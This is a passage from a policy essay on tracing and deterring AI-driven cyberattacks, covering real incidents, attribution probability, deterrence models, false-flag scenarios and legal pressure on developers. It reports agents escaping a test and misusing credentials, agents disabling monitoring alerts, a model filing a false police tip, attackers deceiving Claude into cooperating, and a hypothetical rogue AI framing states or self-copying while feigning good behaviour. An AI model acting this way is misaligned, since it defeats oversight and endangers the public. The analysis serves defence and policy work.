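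### Two cases at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has traced one case to a culprit through its logs, but in another it reported nothing for months. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent ten days investigating its extent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers breached a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and they got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

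The provider's logs helped answer all three questions. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic can monitor, so there was no doubt about which model was used. The accounts led Anthropic towards the operator, and the instructions showed that people had intended the intrusions. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the operator was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report does not explain what tied the accounts to China, so outsiders can't judge how strong that link is.

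The victims would have found this attack hard to trace by themselves. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use, so they left little distinctive code that investigators could match with earlier attacks, as the FBI did after the Sony hack. Anthropic could see only the work that went through Claude. If attackers divided the work among several companies' models, each company would see only part of the operation, and that part might look harmless.

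The other case caused far less harm. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic had both made and run the model, so nobody had to trace a foreign hacker or compare stolen credentials. It still took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, and people rarely investigate who sent a spam message.

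| Incident | When the agents acted | When someone identified the operator | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems packages | 11–12 May 2026 | By 11 September 2026 | Outside researchers |
| Probing of Hugging Face | 13 May 2026 | August (in part) and September 2026 | OpenAI, then an outside researcher |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
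| False police tip | July 2026 | About two months later | Anthropic |

The quick result came in the one case where two organisations investigated at the same time, each with its own evidence. In the other three cases, the operator was a leading AI company that could have searched its own systems, but tracing the attack still took months.

### What could make tracing easier

One proposal is to give each AI agent an identifier, a signed code that names the agent's operator and that websites can check. The "oai" labels on RubyGems worked as accidental identifiers, although anyone could have faked them. A signature is much harder to fake because producing one takes a secret key. But a rogue AI would have no reason to carry an identifier, and it could steal a key or hijack an agent that had one. OpenAI's agents got into several services by using other people's credentials.

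Identifiers might do more to clear innocent agents than to catch guilty ones. In the earlier example with 5,000 equally likely attackers, suppose that 4,950 carried identifiers and their operators' logs showed that they had been doing something else. That would leave 50 suspects. To be 90 per cent sure that a particular one was guilty, investigators would need evidence about 440 times as likely to appear if it was guilty as if it was innocent, down from 45,000 times. This depends on the logs being honest and complete. Few operators would bother with identifiers unless websites refused or restricted agents without them.

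Model providers could also search their logs on a victim's behalf. After the blackout, investigators could send every major provider some of the commands the intruder typed and ask whether its models wrote them. Finding no match would also be informative. Suppose investigators think there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI was using a provider's model, and an 80 per cent chance that the providers would find a match if it was. If every provider searches and finds nothing, the chance that the AI was using a provider's model falls to 23 per cent. It was then probably using a self-hosted model, one that runs on computers its user controls, but investigators would not know where those computers were.

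No one except perhaps the operator keeps such logs for a self-hosted model. A company can easily work this way, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the attack it had suffered. Commercial models' safety filters had blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers, and none of the data left the company. An attacker who did the same would leave no provider with anything to search. If the attacker rented the machines, the cloud company might notice heavy use or strange traffic, but it would not normally see what the model was writing.

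Chip location checks would help find the hardware. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which needs dozens of accelerators to run well, the checks could give investigators a list of places to look.

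The checks would not show what the chips were computing. They would be most useful against a cluster that nobody admitted to owning, but the blackout AI runs on rented servers and office computers, whose owners already know where they are. Chips sold without the feature, including the gaming cards that can run smaller models, would not be on the list.

Of these aids, only reporting deadlines are already law. From 1 January 2027, New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers. California already requires reports within 15 days. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so they limit only the delay between discovery and reporting. OpenAI went public the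 day after it made the connection with Hugging Face. In the RubyGems case, most of the delay came before OpenAI's employees knew, and a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that part.

If a rogue AI has no operator, nobody running it can report its attacks. The most useful report would come earlier, from a developer that discovered a copy of its model had escaped. If the developer told the authorities which model it was, when it had escaped, how it tended to behave and how much hardware it needed, investigators of a blackout three months later would start with a suspect. But the developer would have reasons to keep quiet, since an admission might bring a lawsuit like the one California filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. And if the AI was an open-weight model, there might be no escape to report.

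## Retaliating when the evidence is uncertain

Investigators of a blackout may never produce more than a list of suspects with a probability for each. The head of government then has to decide what probability is high enough to justify retaliating, which depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do.

### The confidence threshold

Let G be the value of striking the guilty party and C the cost of striking an innocent one. If the government thinks a suspect is guilty with probability p, a strike is worth pG − (1 − p)C on average. That is more than zero only when p exceeds

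C / (G + C)

If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for retaliating is 90 per cent confidence that the attribution is correct. If the harm and good are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent.

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 60 per cent chance that a hostile state carried out an attack, a 30 per cent chance that criminals did, and a 10 per cent chance that a rogue AI did. In the altered control software, they then find odd phrasing that language models often produce. They estimate that it would appear in 60 per cent of attacks by a rogue AI and 15 per cent of attacks by people, some of whom write code with AI tools. The phrasing is four times as likely if the AI is responsible, so they multiply its 10 by four, leave the other two figures unchanged, and divide each by the new total of 130. The probability that the AI is responsible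 rises to about 31 per cent.

States and criminals can plant odd phrasing to make the AI look guilty. If they did so often enough that it turned up in 40 per cent of their attacks, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to appear in an attack by the AI as in one of theirs, and finding it would raise the probability that the AI was guilty to about 14 per cent.

| Suspect | Before the clue | After a clue nobody plants | After a clue others sometimes plant |
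|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 60% | 46% | 57% |
| Criminals | 30% | 23% | 29% |
| Rogue AI | 10% | 31% | 14% |

The state remains the leading suspect in both cases, but no suspect has close to a 90 per cent probability of guilt. To reach that level for the AI, the evidence would have to be 81 times as likely if it was guilty as if it was not, compared with six times for the state. Four independent clues as strong as the unplanted phrasing would be enough to reach 90 per cent for the AI. It would take 11 of the weaker kind, and those might not be independent, because someone who planted one could have planted them all.

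The threshold also depends on the response. Bombing another state's military hackers could start a war, so C is very large. Disconnecting servers harms bystanders whether or not the AI is guilty. In the earlier example, cutting off all the suspect machines cost $20 billion and prevented $27 billion of further harm on average if the AI's copies shared a flaw. The government should do it only if it is more than 74 per cent sure (20/27) that the AI is responsible. If spare generators and food reserves cut the cost to $4 billion, the threshold would fall to about 15 per cent, and even weak forensic evidence like the unplanted clue would justify acting.

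### How one attacker gives cover to another

The threshold rule treats the suspects' behaviour as fixed, but attackers can work out roughly what a government will let pass. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this mathematically, with cyberattacks in mind.

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets a chance to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal representing all its evidence, such as the target, the servers involved and the style of the code. One possible signal is business as usual, so the defender can miss an attack. It can also see signs of an attack when nobody has attacked, or blame the wrong attacker. It uses the same threshold rule as above to decide whom, if anyone, to retaliate against.

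An attacker strikes when its gain is greater than the loss from retaliation multiplied by how much striking raises the chance of retaliation. As with assurance, a party that would suffer mistaken retaliation anyway has less reason to hold back. In equilibrium, each attacker does the best it can given how the defender will respond, and the defender's suspicions match how often each attacker strikes. Baliga and colleagues prove that there is only one such equilibrium.

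Their main finding follows from the fact that more suspicion of one possible attacker means less suspicion of the others. If the hostile state in the example began attacking twice as often, the probability that the AI was responsible, given the unplanted clue, would be 21 per cent instead of 31. The AI and the criminals would both face less risk of retaliation and have more reason to attack. A government that threatens only its most active rivals therefore encourages everybody else to attack, and those attacks then make the rivals less suspect.

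Better detection can make matters worse. In one of the researchers' examples, Iran may be attacked by Israel or Saudi Arabia, and it retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of all attacks. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right, but evidence pointing to Israel is right only 76 per cent of the time, because some Saudi attacks look Israeli. Iran retaliates on either kind of evidence, which limits Israel to attacking at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent.

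Then Iran starts detecting Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Because an attack that looks Saudi may now be Israeli, the evidence against Saudi Arabia becomes too weak to act on, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. An attack that looks Israeli is then more likely to be Saudi than before, so Iran stops retaliating at all, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

A very precise clue can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States learns that North Korean hackers sometimes leave a particular snippet of code. Finding the snippet proves their guilt, but when it is missing, American analysts suspect a false alarm because they think the North Koreans would probably have left it. In the researchers' example, North Korea responds by attacking at 33 per cent of its opportunities instead of 25 per cent. Investigators with a reliable fingerprint for one AI model's writing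 would have the same problem whenever they didn't find it.

Other improvements always help in the model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute. The harmful cases also require attackers to know roughly what the defender can see, so a forensic method unknown to the blackout AI could only help investigators.

In the model, a defender that can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation always suffers fewer attacks, but the best policy may involve less retaliation after some kinds of evidence. In an example with one strong and one middling kind of evidence, an uncommitted defender retaliates half the time after either, while the best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence. Because this commitment prevents so many attacks, middling evidence becomes more likely to be a false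 alarm. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends that American policymakers retaliate hard when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't.

A defender with a mild option may be tempted to depart from such a policy. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's choices always strengthens deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it, because an unsure defender will use the weaker weapon where it would otherwise have used the stronger. Freezing a suspicious cloud account would count as a weaker weapon. The option is probably still worth having after the blackout, because a frozen server gives investigators evidence. The model omits this benefit, since its defender learns nothing by retaliating.

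The researchers illustrate their argument with real incidents but don't test it against data. They also assume that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate and be able to, which is doubtful when the culprit is an AI on hidden machines.

### A suspect with nothing to strike

An attacker that gains more from attacking than retaliation could take from it will attack at every chance, whatever the defender's threshold. The AI that needed only one surviving copy was one of these, with about 7 to lose and 29 to gain. In the model, the presence of such an attacker weakens deterrence against all the others.

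Suppose a state would gain from an attack but lose more from retaliation. If it is the only suspect, any attack the defender detects must be its own, and certain retaliation deters it. Now suppose a rogue AI has as many chances to attack and takes them all, and the evidence points to the right culprit 80 per cent of the time. Even if the state also attacked at every chance, evidence against it would be right only 80 per cent of the time. A defender that must be 90 per cent sure before retaliating would never retaliate, so the state could attack freely.

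If the evidence were right 95 per cent of the time, the defender would become 90 per cent confident that the state was responsible once the state attacked on about 47 per cent of its opportunities. The state would settle near that rate, because attacking more often would bring retaliation. Better attribution therefore restores some deterrence, but the state still attacks far more than it would if the AI did not exist.

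Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, are more pessimistic about attribution. In their model, the victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that the victim's response would hurt it. Blaming a vulnerable attacker benefits the victim, but blaming an invulnerable one makes the victim look weak or invites further attacks. An invulnerable attacker should always attack, and the victim cannot change that by improving its forensics. Attacks are deterred only by reducing the attacker's gain or increasing its loss. That seems right for an AI with nothing to lose, but the model contains only one possible attacker, so the attacker cannot hide behind someone else. In the example with the state and the AI, better forensics helps because it makes hiding harder.

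Their model also includes the cost of doing nothing, which can be high after an attack that has killed people. If n is that cost, the threshold becomes

(C − n) / (G + C)

With G at 1 and C at 9, a public outcry that harms the government by 5 lowers the threshold for retaliating from 90 per cent to 40. After the unplanted clue, the government put the probability that the hostile state was guilty at 46 per cent. It would now strike the state even though it thought the state was probably innocent, provided that striking someone would calm the public. It would not strike the AI, which it thought had a 31 per cent chance of being guilty, and it might not know where to strike it anyway. Outcry therefore tends to push retaliation towards a suspect whose location is known.

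Edwards and colleagues see this kind of pressure in the American response to the theft of Democratic Party emails during the 2016 election. Growing public criticism led the government to blame Russia openly, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Russia.

### What officials did without a culprit

RAND's four exercises put officials and analysts in roughly this position. For the first half, nobody could tell them who had attacked Los Angeles. By the second half, the AI agents responsible had begun taking over factories, but they never communicated with the players, and nobody knew their goals.

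The players could not confront China and also ask for its help against a rogue AI, so a wrong strike on China would do more harm than the threshold rule first suggests. The United States would risk a war and lose the partner it would most need if an AI were the real attacker. C should include both harms.

Smith and colleagues report that uncertainty about further attacks also inclined players towards more aggressive responses, and towards preventive steps that were themselves disruptive. In the formula, fear of another attack counts against waiting, as public outcry does. This fear is probably strongest in the first days, when the evidence is weakest.

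The players would have taken some denial measures, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres, whoever was guilty. These measures require no particular level of confidence in the attribution, because their value doesn't depend on the culprit. The players called them "no-regret" options, although isolating a data centre does cut off every customer inside. They were unsure which infrastructure to unplug first and what economic side effects emergency measures would have. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy with the crisis.

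The exercises had only 50 places in all, and current or former officials filled 17 of them. One group of 12 had a single official and nine junior analysts. Players needed no preparation, and the organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs. RAND's analysts drew the findings from notes of the discussions, and their report doesn't give how many players favoured each response. Every player was on the American side, so nobody played China's response to a mistaken strike. RAND intends to run the scenario again, perhaps giving players the means to trace the attack quickly. That would show whether better attribution changes what officials choose or only makes them more comfortable with their choices.

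### Starting a war by false flag

If officials respond very differently to China and to a rogue AI, the AI could gain by making its attack look Chinese, because two governments preparing for war with each other will not cooperate to shut it down. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party deliberately starts between two powers.

Framing a suspect takes less evidence when the victim already distrusts it. In the blackout example, a planted clue that seemed six times as likely if the hostile state was guilty as if it was innocent would raise suspicion of that state from 60 per cent to 90, enough for the victim to strike. If suspicion started at 10 per cent, the clue would have to seem 81 times as likely. Baliga and colleagues get a similar result when they let one attacker in their model imitate others. It tends to imitate those that attack often, are easy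 to detect and identify, and are easy to copy. As examples of imitation, they cite the Olympics forgery that pointed to North Korea and a US National Security Agency report that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

A government that expects attackers to frame others will trust the obvious evidence less. In the early 2000s, in a case known as Titan Rain, hackers broke into US military networks and took Army helicopter specifications and flight-planning software. Investigators traced the attacks to internet addresses in China, but the United States didn't retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains this by the difficulty of attribution. China's reputation for hacking tempts others to route attacks through Chinese computers, and that possibility lets Chinese hackers deny their own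 attacks. Such caution helps prevent a catalytic war, but it weakens deterrence against the suspected state.

Governments sometimes act before they are sure who attacked them. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, investigators blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. They hadn't tried to frame Iraq, but the looming conflict had made it the natural suspect. An AI that follows the news could time an attack to exploit this kind of suspicion.

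Edwards and colleagues explain that a third party's false flag or an accident can break a peace only if the victim blames the wrong rival and acts on that belief, and the rival then decides that attacking in return is worthwhile. The rival is much less uncertain than the victim, because it knows that it is innocent and, if the retaliation is open, who carried it out. If the retaliation is covert, the rival may be unable to tell who hit it and may do nothing. Baliga and colleagues suggest that this confusion could prevent wider escalation, though they leave the idea for future work.

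An AI agent could also set off this sequence by accident. If the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test had broken into a Chinese government platform instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have found traces leading to an American company. Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the break-in.

A rogue AI might not want a war. Even a conventional war could cut the power to the data centres it runs on, and a nuclear one could destroy the factories that make its chips. An AI that still depends on both would do better with a long quarrel that kept two governments from cooperating. To sustain one, it would not need to make either government more than 90 per cent certain of the other's guilt. It would only have to keep them suspicious of each other, which takes weaker forgeries and leaves less for investigators to examine.

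### Hotlines and joint investigations

Players in all four RAND exercises said that a back channel to China about rogue AI would help, and that governments should set it up before they need it. The US and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, following a September 2026 summit in Washington (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree*, Associated Press). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also includes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November.

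The plan was still vague two months later. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

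A telephone call would do little by itself to clear an innocent state, because a guilty government would deny causing the blackout too. Letting the victim's investigators check evidence would help more. Suppose the planted clue had raised the estimated probability of China's guilt to 90 per cent, and that China would open the logs of the suspect servers 60 per cent of the time if innocent and 10 per cent of the time if guilty. Opening the logs would then lower that probability to 60 per cent, well below the threshold for a strike.

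The request could also backfire, because an innocent government might refuse in order to protect its own spying operations on the same servers. On these numbers, a refusal would raise suspicion from 90 per cent to about 95. Investigators could make such a refusal less likely by asking for less, such as one rented machine's records for one week. A neutral laboratory could examine them and report only whether they matched the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their match by comparing a few clues, without sharing all their records.

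The channel could be more useful before an attack than after one. If China had warned the United States a month before the blackout that a model had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, investigators might have started with a 40 per cent probability that a rogue AI was responsible, instead of 10 per cent. The same unplanted clue would then have raised that probability to about 73 per cent, close to the 74 per cent needed to disconnect the suspect servers without preparation.

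But a government planning an attack could abuse such warnings by first reporting that an AI had escaped and then blaming it for the attack. A warning would be harder to abuse if it included samples of the model's code, or the model itself, which investigators could compare with what they found in the substations.

The channel between Washington and Beijing would also have to survive the attack. Participants in one RAND exercise thought that the rogue AI in their scenario would have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and they wanted secure equipment ready in advance. The AI might also impersonate officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarises a meeting of about fifty experts in July 2025, predicts that AI will strengthen attacks that exploit people's trust, including faked voices and video. An AI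 that could imitate a Chinese official on the line could do more damage with one call than by planting code. Staff who already know each other would be harder to fool, which is a practical reason for Washington and Beijing to develop what Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call a habit of talking.

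## Threatening the people, companies and states an AI depends on

Good forensic work and a reliable hotline might establish who caused the blackout, but the AI could still have too little to lose for a threat to deter it. The company that trained it, the people it pays and the states it runs in have much more to lose. Governments considered similar indirect threats after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because terrorist groups also have no cities and often no known location.

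The Bush administration at first expected threats against such groups to fail. In a June 2002 speech that Levi quotes in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), President Bush said that deterrence "means nothing" against networks with "no nation or citizens to defend." His National Security Strategy, published that September, also said that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists.

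### What terrorists and their backers can lose

The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) disagreed, pointing out in *Deterring Terrorism* that a large attack takes many people, such as leaders, financiers, suppliers and foot soldiers, and that some of them care less about the cause than others. A wealthy donor, for example, may not be willing to risk prison, even if the bomber is willing to die.

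They also advised governments to threaten people early in a plot, when success is still doubtful. Suppose a supporter values a successful attack at 100. A year before the attack, when the chance of success is 3 per cent, taking part is worth 3 to him, so an expected punishment of 5 would deter him. On the eve of the attack, when the chance is 30 per cent, taking part is worth 30 and the same punishment is too small.

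For groups whose members would accept any personal risk, Trager and Zagorcheva recommended threatening the cause itself. The US and Philippine governments accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group, and could withdraw the concessions if it helped al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva also cited a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged that it had generally held. The agreement limited the violence for about a decade, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006, a few months after the article appeared.

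The argument about less committed helpers fits an AI that pays people, since they would be working for money. The argument about financiers fits less well, because an AI can earn or steal what it needs. Threatening an AI's cause requires knowing what the cause is. Terrorist groups usually announce their demands, but the blackout AI has announced nothing. If it cared about animal welfare, a government could tighten the rules on factory farming and threaten to loosen them if it attacked again. That would reward threats, as an allowance paid after an attack would. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge the same risk with terrorist groups.

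They also warn that a determined group may hold back only to prepare a larger strike. That is more worrying with an AI, which could keep copying itself while appearing to behave well.

Their answer to the difficulty of finding terrorists applies least well to an AI. Many terrorist groups operate from known bases, as al-Qaeda did in Afghanistan, and states have found members of other groups by devoting enough resources to the search. An AI can send its files to another country within hours, and it may have no members to find.

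### States that shelter an AI

A state that knowingly gave a rogue AI a home would be a better target for threats. In *The Sham of All Fears*, Lieber and Press (2013) asked whether a state could secretly give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. They reasoned that a leader who did not fear retaliation could attack directly, so the only point of using terrorists would be to stay anonymous. To see how likely a state was to stay anonymous, they used a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*.

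| Terrorist attacks | Share that investigators traced to a culprit |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths, anywhere | 40 per cent |
| More than 100 deaths, anywhere | 73 per cent |
| 10 or more deaths, on the territory of the US or a major ally | 97 per cent (36 of 37) |

Lieber and Press thought it would be easy to trace an attack from the terrorist group to its sponsor. Few states sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Among those states, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they credited past successes in tracing attacks more to intercepted calls, informers, routine police work and tips from allies than to laboratory forensics.

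The 97 per cent figure is based on only 37 attacks, so the true rate could be nearer 90. The rates probably rise with the death toll because governments search harder after worse attacks. The rates also come from attacks by people, whose accomplices can inform on them, and an AI may have no accomplices.

The reasoning still applies to a state that lets an AI use its data centres in return for, say, help with hacking. An AI that needs dozens of accelerators might want such a protector. The state has cities and an economy to lose, so even a small chance that the victim would trace the attack could deter it from helping. Trager and Zagorcheva expect that powerful states can usually deter sponsors from supporting large attacks, though not always small ones, because the response is likely to match the scale of the attack.

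A state accused of releasing an AI could claim that it had escaped. When a reader suggested that a government caught supplying a bomb might blame a few disloyal officers, Press imagined an adviser recommending this excuse to Iran's supreme leader and predicted that the adviser would be hanged. The excuse is more believable for an AI because, unlike a bomb, an AI can leave by itself. OpenAI's agents left their test environment without anyone telling them to. Suppose nine states lose an AI by accident for every one that releases an AI on purpose. If a rogue AI is then traced to a state's laboratory, there is a 10 per cent chance that the state released it deliberately, far below the 90 per cent threshold used earlier for a dangerous strike.

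### States that are careless

Gallucci (2006), a former diplomat who led the US negotiations for a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, proposed a policy of "expanded deterrence". It would threaten retaliation against any state whose nuclear weapons or materials reached terrorists, whether the state had deliberately handed them over or merely failed to guard them. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) argues similarly for a "negligence doctrine", and compares it to the rule in US law that a person who lends a gun to someone they know is reckless can be liable for the resulting harm.

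The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff”* (2013), accepted Lieber and Press's conclusion that states are unlikely to deliberately give terrorists nuclear weapons, but thought terrorists much more likely to steal nuclear material. Similarly, AIs would probably escape by accident more often than anyone would release them deliberately.

US counterterrorism policy includes a limited threat of this kind. In February 2008 Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, said the United States would hold "fully accountable" any state that supported or enabled terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. According to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and does not commit the United States to retaliate.

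Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008) opposes threatening careless states. Levi found it implausible that the United States would use military force against Russia over stolen material, and thought economic or political threats would be too weak to change much. He also argued that Russia and Pakistan had a stronger reason to guard their stockpiles, because domestic terrorists were more likely to attack Moscow or Islamabad than Washington. He made an exception for North Korea, whose leaders might sell a weapon deliberately if they did not fear retaliation.

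Suppose first that the blackout AI had escaped from a foreign laboratory. If investigators seized a copy, they could compare its weights with the laboratory's file, and a match across billions of numbers would leave almost no doubt about its origin. That is better evidence than they could get about most attackers. But Levi's objections apply. A government would hardly go to war with China over a Chinese company's mistake, and China would already have a strong reason to be careful because the escaped AI might attack Chinese networks first.

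Punishing the maker would also not deter the AI unless the AI cared about its maker. If it wanted to harm its maker, a firm promise to punish the country it came from would make attacks more attractive. A rival that stole the model could also use it in attacks to get that country punished.

Suppose the AI is an open-weight model running on hacked office computers in a dozen countries. No single state let it loose, and the victim would be threatening a dozen governments, many of them friendly, while needing help from their police. An article from the Hoover Institution proposes extending deterrence to anyone who could have stopped a catastrophic attack and chose not to. This makes sense for a cloud company that ignores obvious warnings, but much less for a dentist who didn't know an AI was using the front-desk computer.

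### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Threats against an AI's makers could also come before any attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In this standoff, one state's attempt to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers its rivals. The state could use the AI to dominate them, or it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to race ahead.

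The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with spies learning about the project, perhaps by hacking employees' phones. Saboteurs could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that was not enough, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think states can already threaten each other's AI projects in this way. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and burying one could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the cost into hundreds of billions of dollars.

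Unlike a rogue AI, a data centre has a fixed location, and its government has a great deal to lose. But it is still hard to know when to carry out the threat. Nuclear retaliation follows a launch, which satellites can see, whereas under MAIM a state must act on a judgement that a project has become too dangerous, and a data centre training such a model looks much like one serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. An AI inspector might examine the code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, though they describe this as speculative.

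Time may also be short, since by one estimate fully automated AI research could fit a decade of progress into a year. A rival that might have only weeks to act would be tempted to strike on weak evidence, and its target might have nuclear weapons.

That risk also makes the threat of bombing hard to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest placing data centres far from cities and developing cyberattacks that leave few traces, so that states seldom need missiles. But secret sabotage is a poor warning. Training runs often go wrong without any interference, so a company may blame a software bug and learn nothing about its rivals' resolve. Deterrence would have to come from what states openly say they are ready to do.

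The effects of sabotage also might not last, since a company with backups can start again elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to buy time for states to agree on ways to verify what each is building, and they don't claim it would hold for decades.

Against a rogue AI, MAIM's larger weakness is that it stops working once the AI has escaped. Bombing the laboratory then would not hurt the copies elsewhere, and it might destroy records investigators need, like those used to solve the Hugging Face case. Sabotage could even cause an escape, because someone who corrupts a model's training cannot be sure the result will be weak rather than misaligned. A threat aimed at giant projects also would not reach the blackout AI, which could run on a few dozen accelerators. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrain terrorists by keeping dangerous chips and models out of their hands, rather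 than by relying on MAIM.

### Legal pressure on states and developers

Under international law, states are already responsible for some harm that starts on their territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships in its waters, without establishing who had laid them. The court reasoned that Albania must have known about the mines, and that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations endorsed a similar rule for cyberattacks as a voluntary norm. Governments still disagree about whether the rule is binding under international law.

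The word "knowingly" protects most of the dozen countries where the blackout AI runs, at least until someone tells them it is there. The victim could send each government the addresses of the suspect servers, and any government that then did nothing could no longer claim ignorance. This approach suits an AI on stolen computers better than expanded deterrence does, because it requires something each state can do. It also separates states that are unaware of the AI from those protecting it. But the victim has to find the servers first, and an AI that had read the officials' email could move before the police arrived.

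If the law makes a developer pay for the damage its AI does, the developer has a reason to spend money preventing it. But a company with only $1 billion in assets that caused $10 billion of damage could pay only a tenth of it, so the threat of a fine or lawsuit would give it much less reason for care than the harm warrants. Lawmakers could require such companies to carry insurance, and insurers would then want to inspect their security.

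California is testing legal pressure on a large developer. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its way of developing models is a public nuisance. These claims concern the company's safeguards and promises, so the state does not have to show that anyone ordered the break-in.

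According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. In mid-November the case had just begun, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

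California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents of lost control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The suit also asks the court to take away any profits from the alleged violations and to order changes in how the company works. Those changes could affect the next model whatever the size of the fine.

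### How penalties can buy silence

Levi's main objection to punishing careless states was that a state that expects punishment will not report missing nuclear material, so others lose the chance to recover it before terrorists use it. He wanted the United States to rule out retribution in most such cases and offer cooperation. An AI laboratory that has lost a model faces the same choice about whether to report it, and its silence would deprive investigators of their best early clue.

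The California suit may lead lawyers at other companies to advise publishing less. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The suit also provides evidence for compelling disclosure. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators after disclosing only 27 publicly, so the investigation seems to have brought out more than voluntary reporting did.

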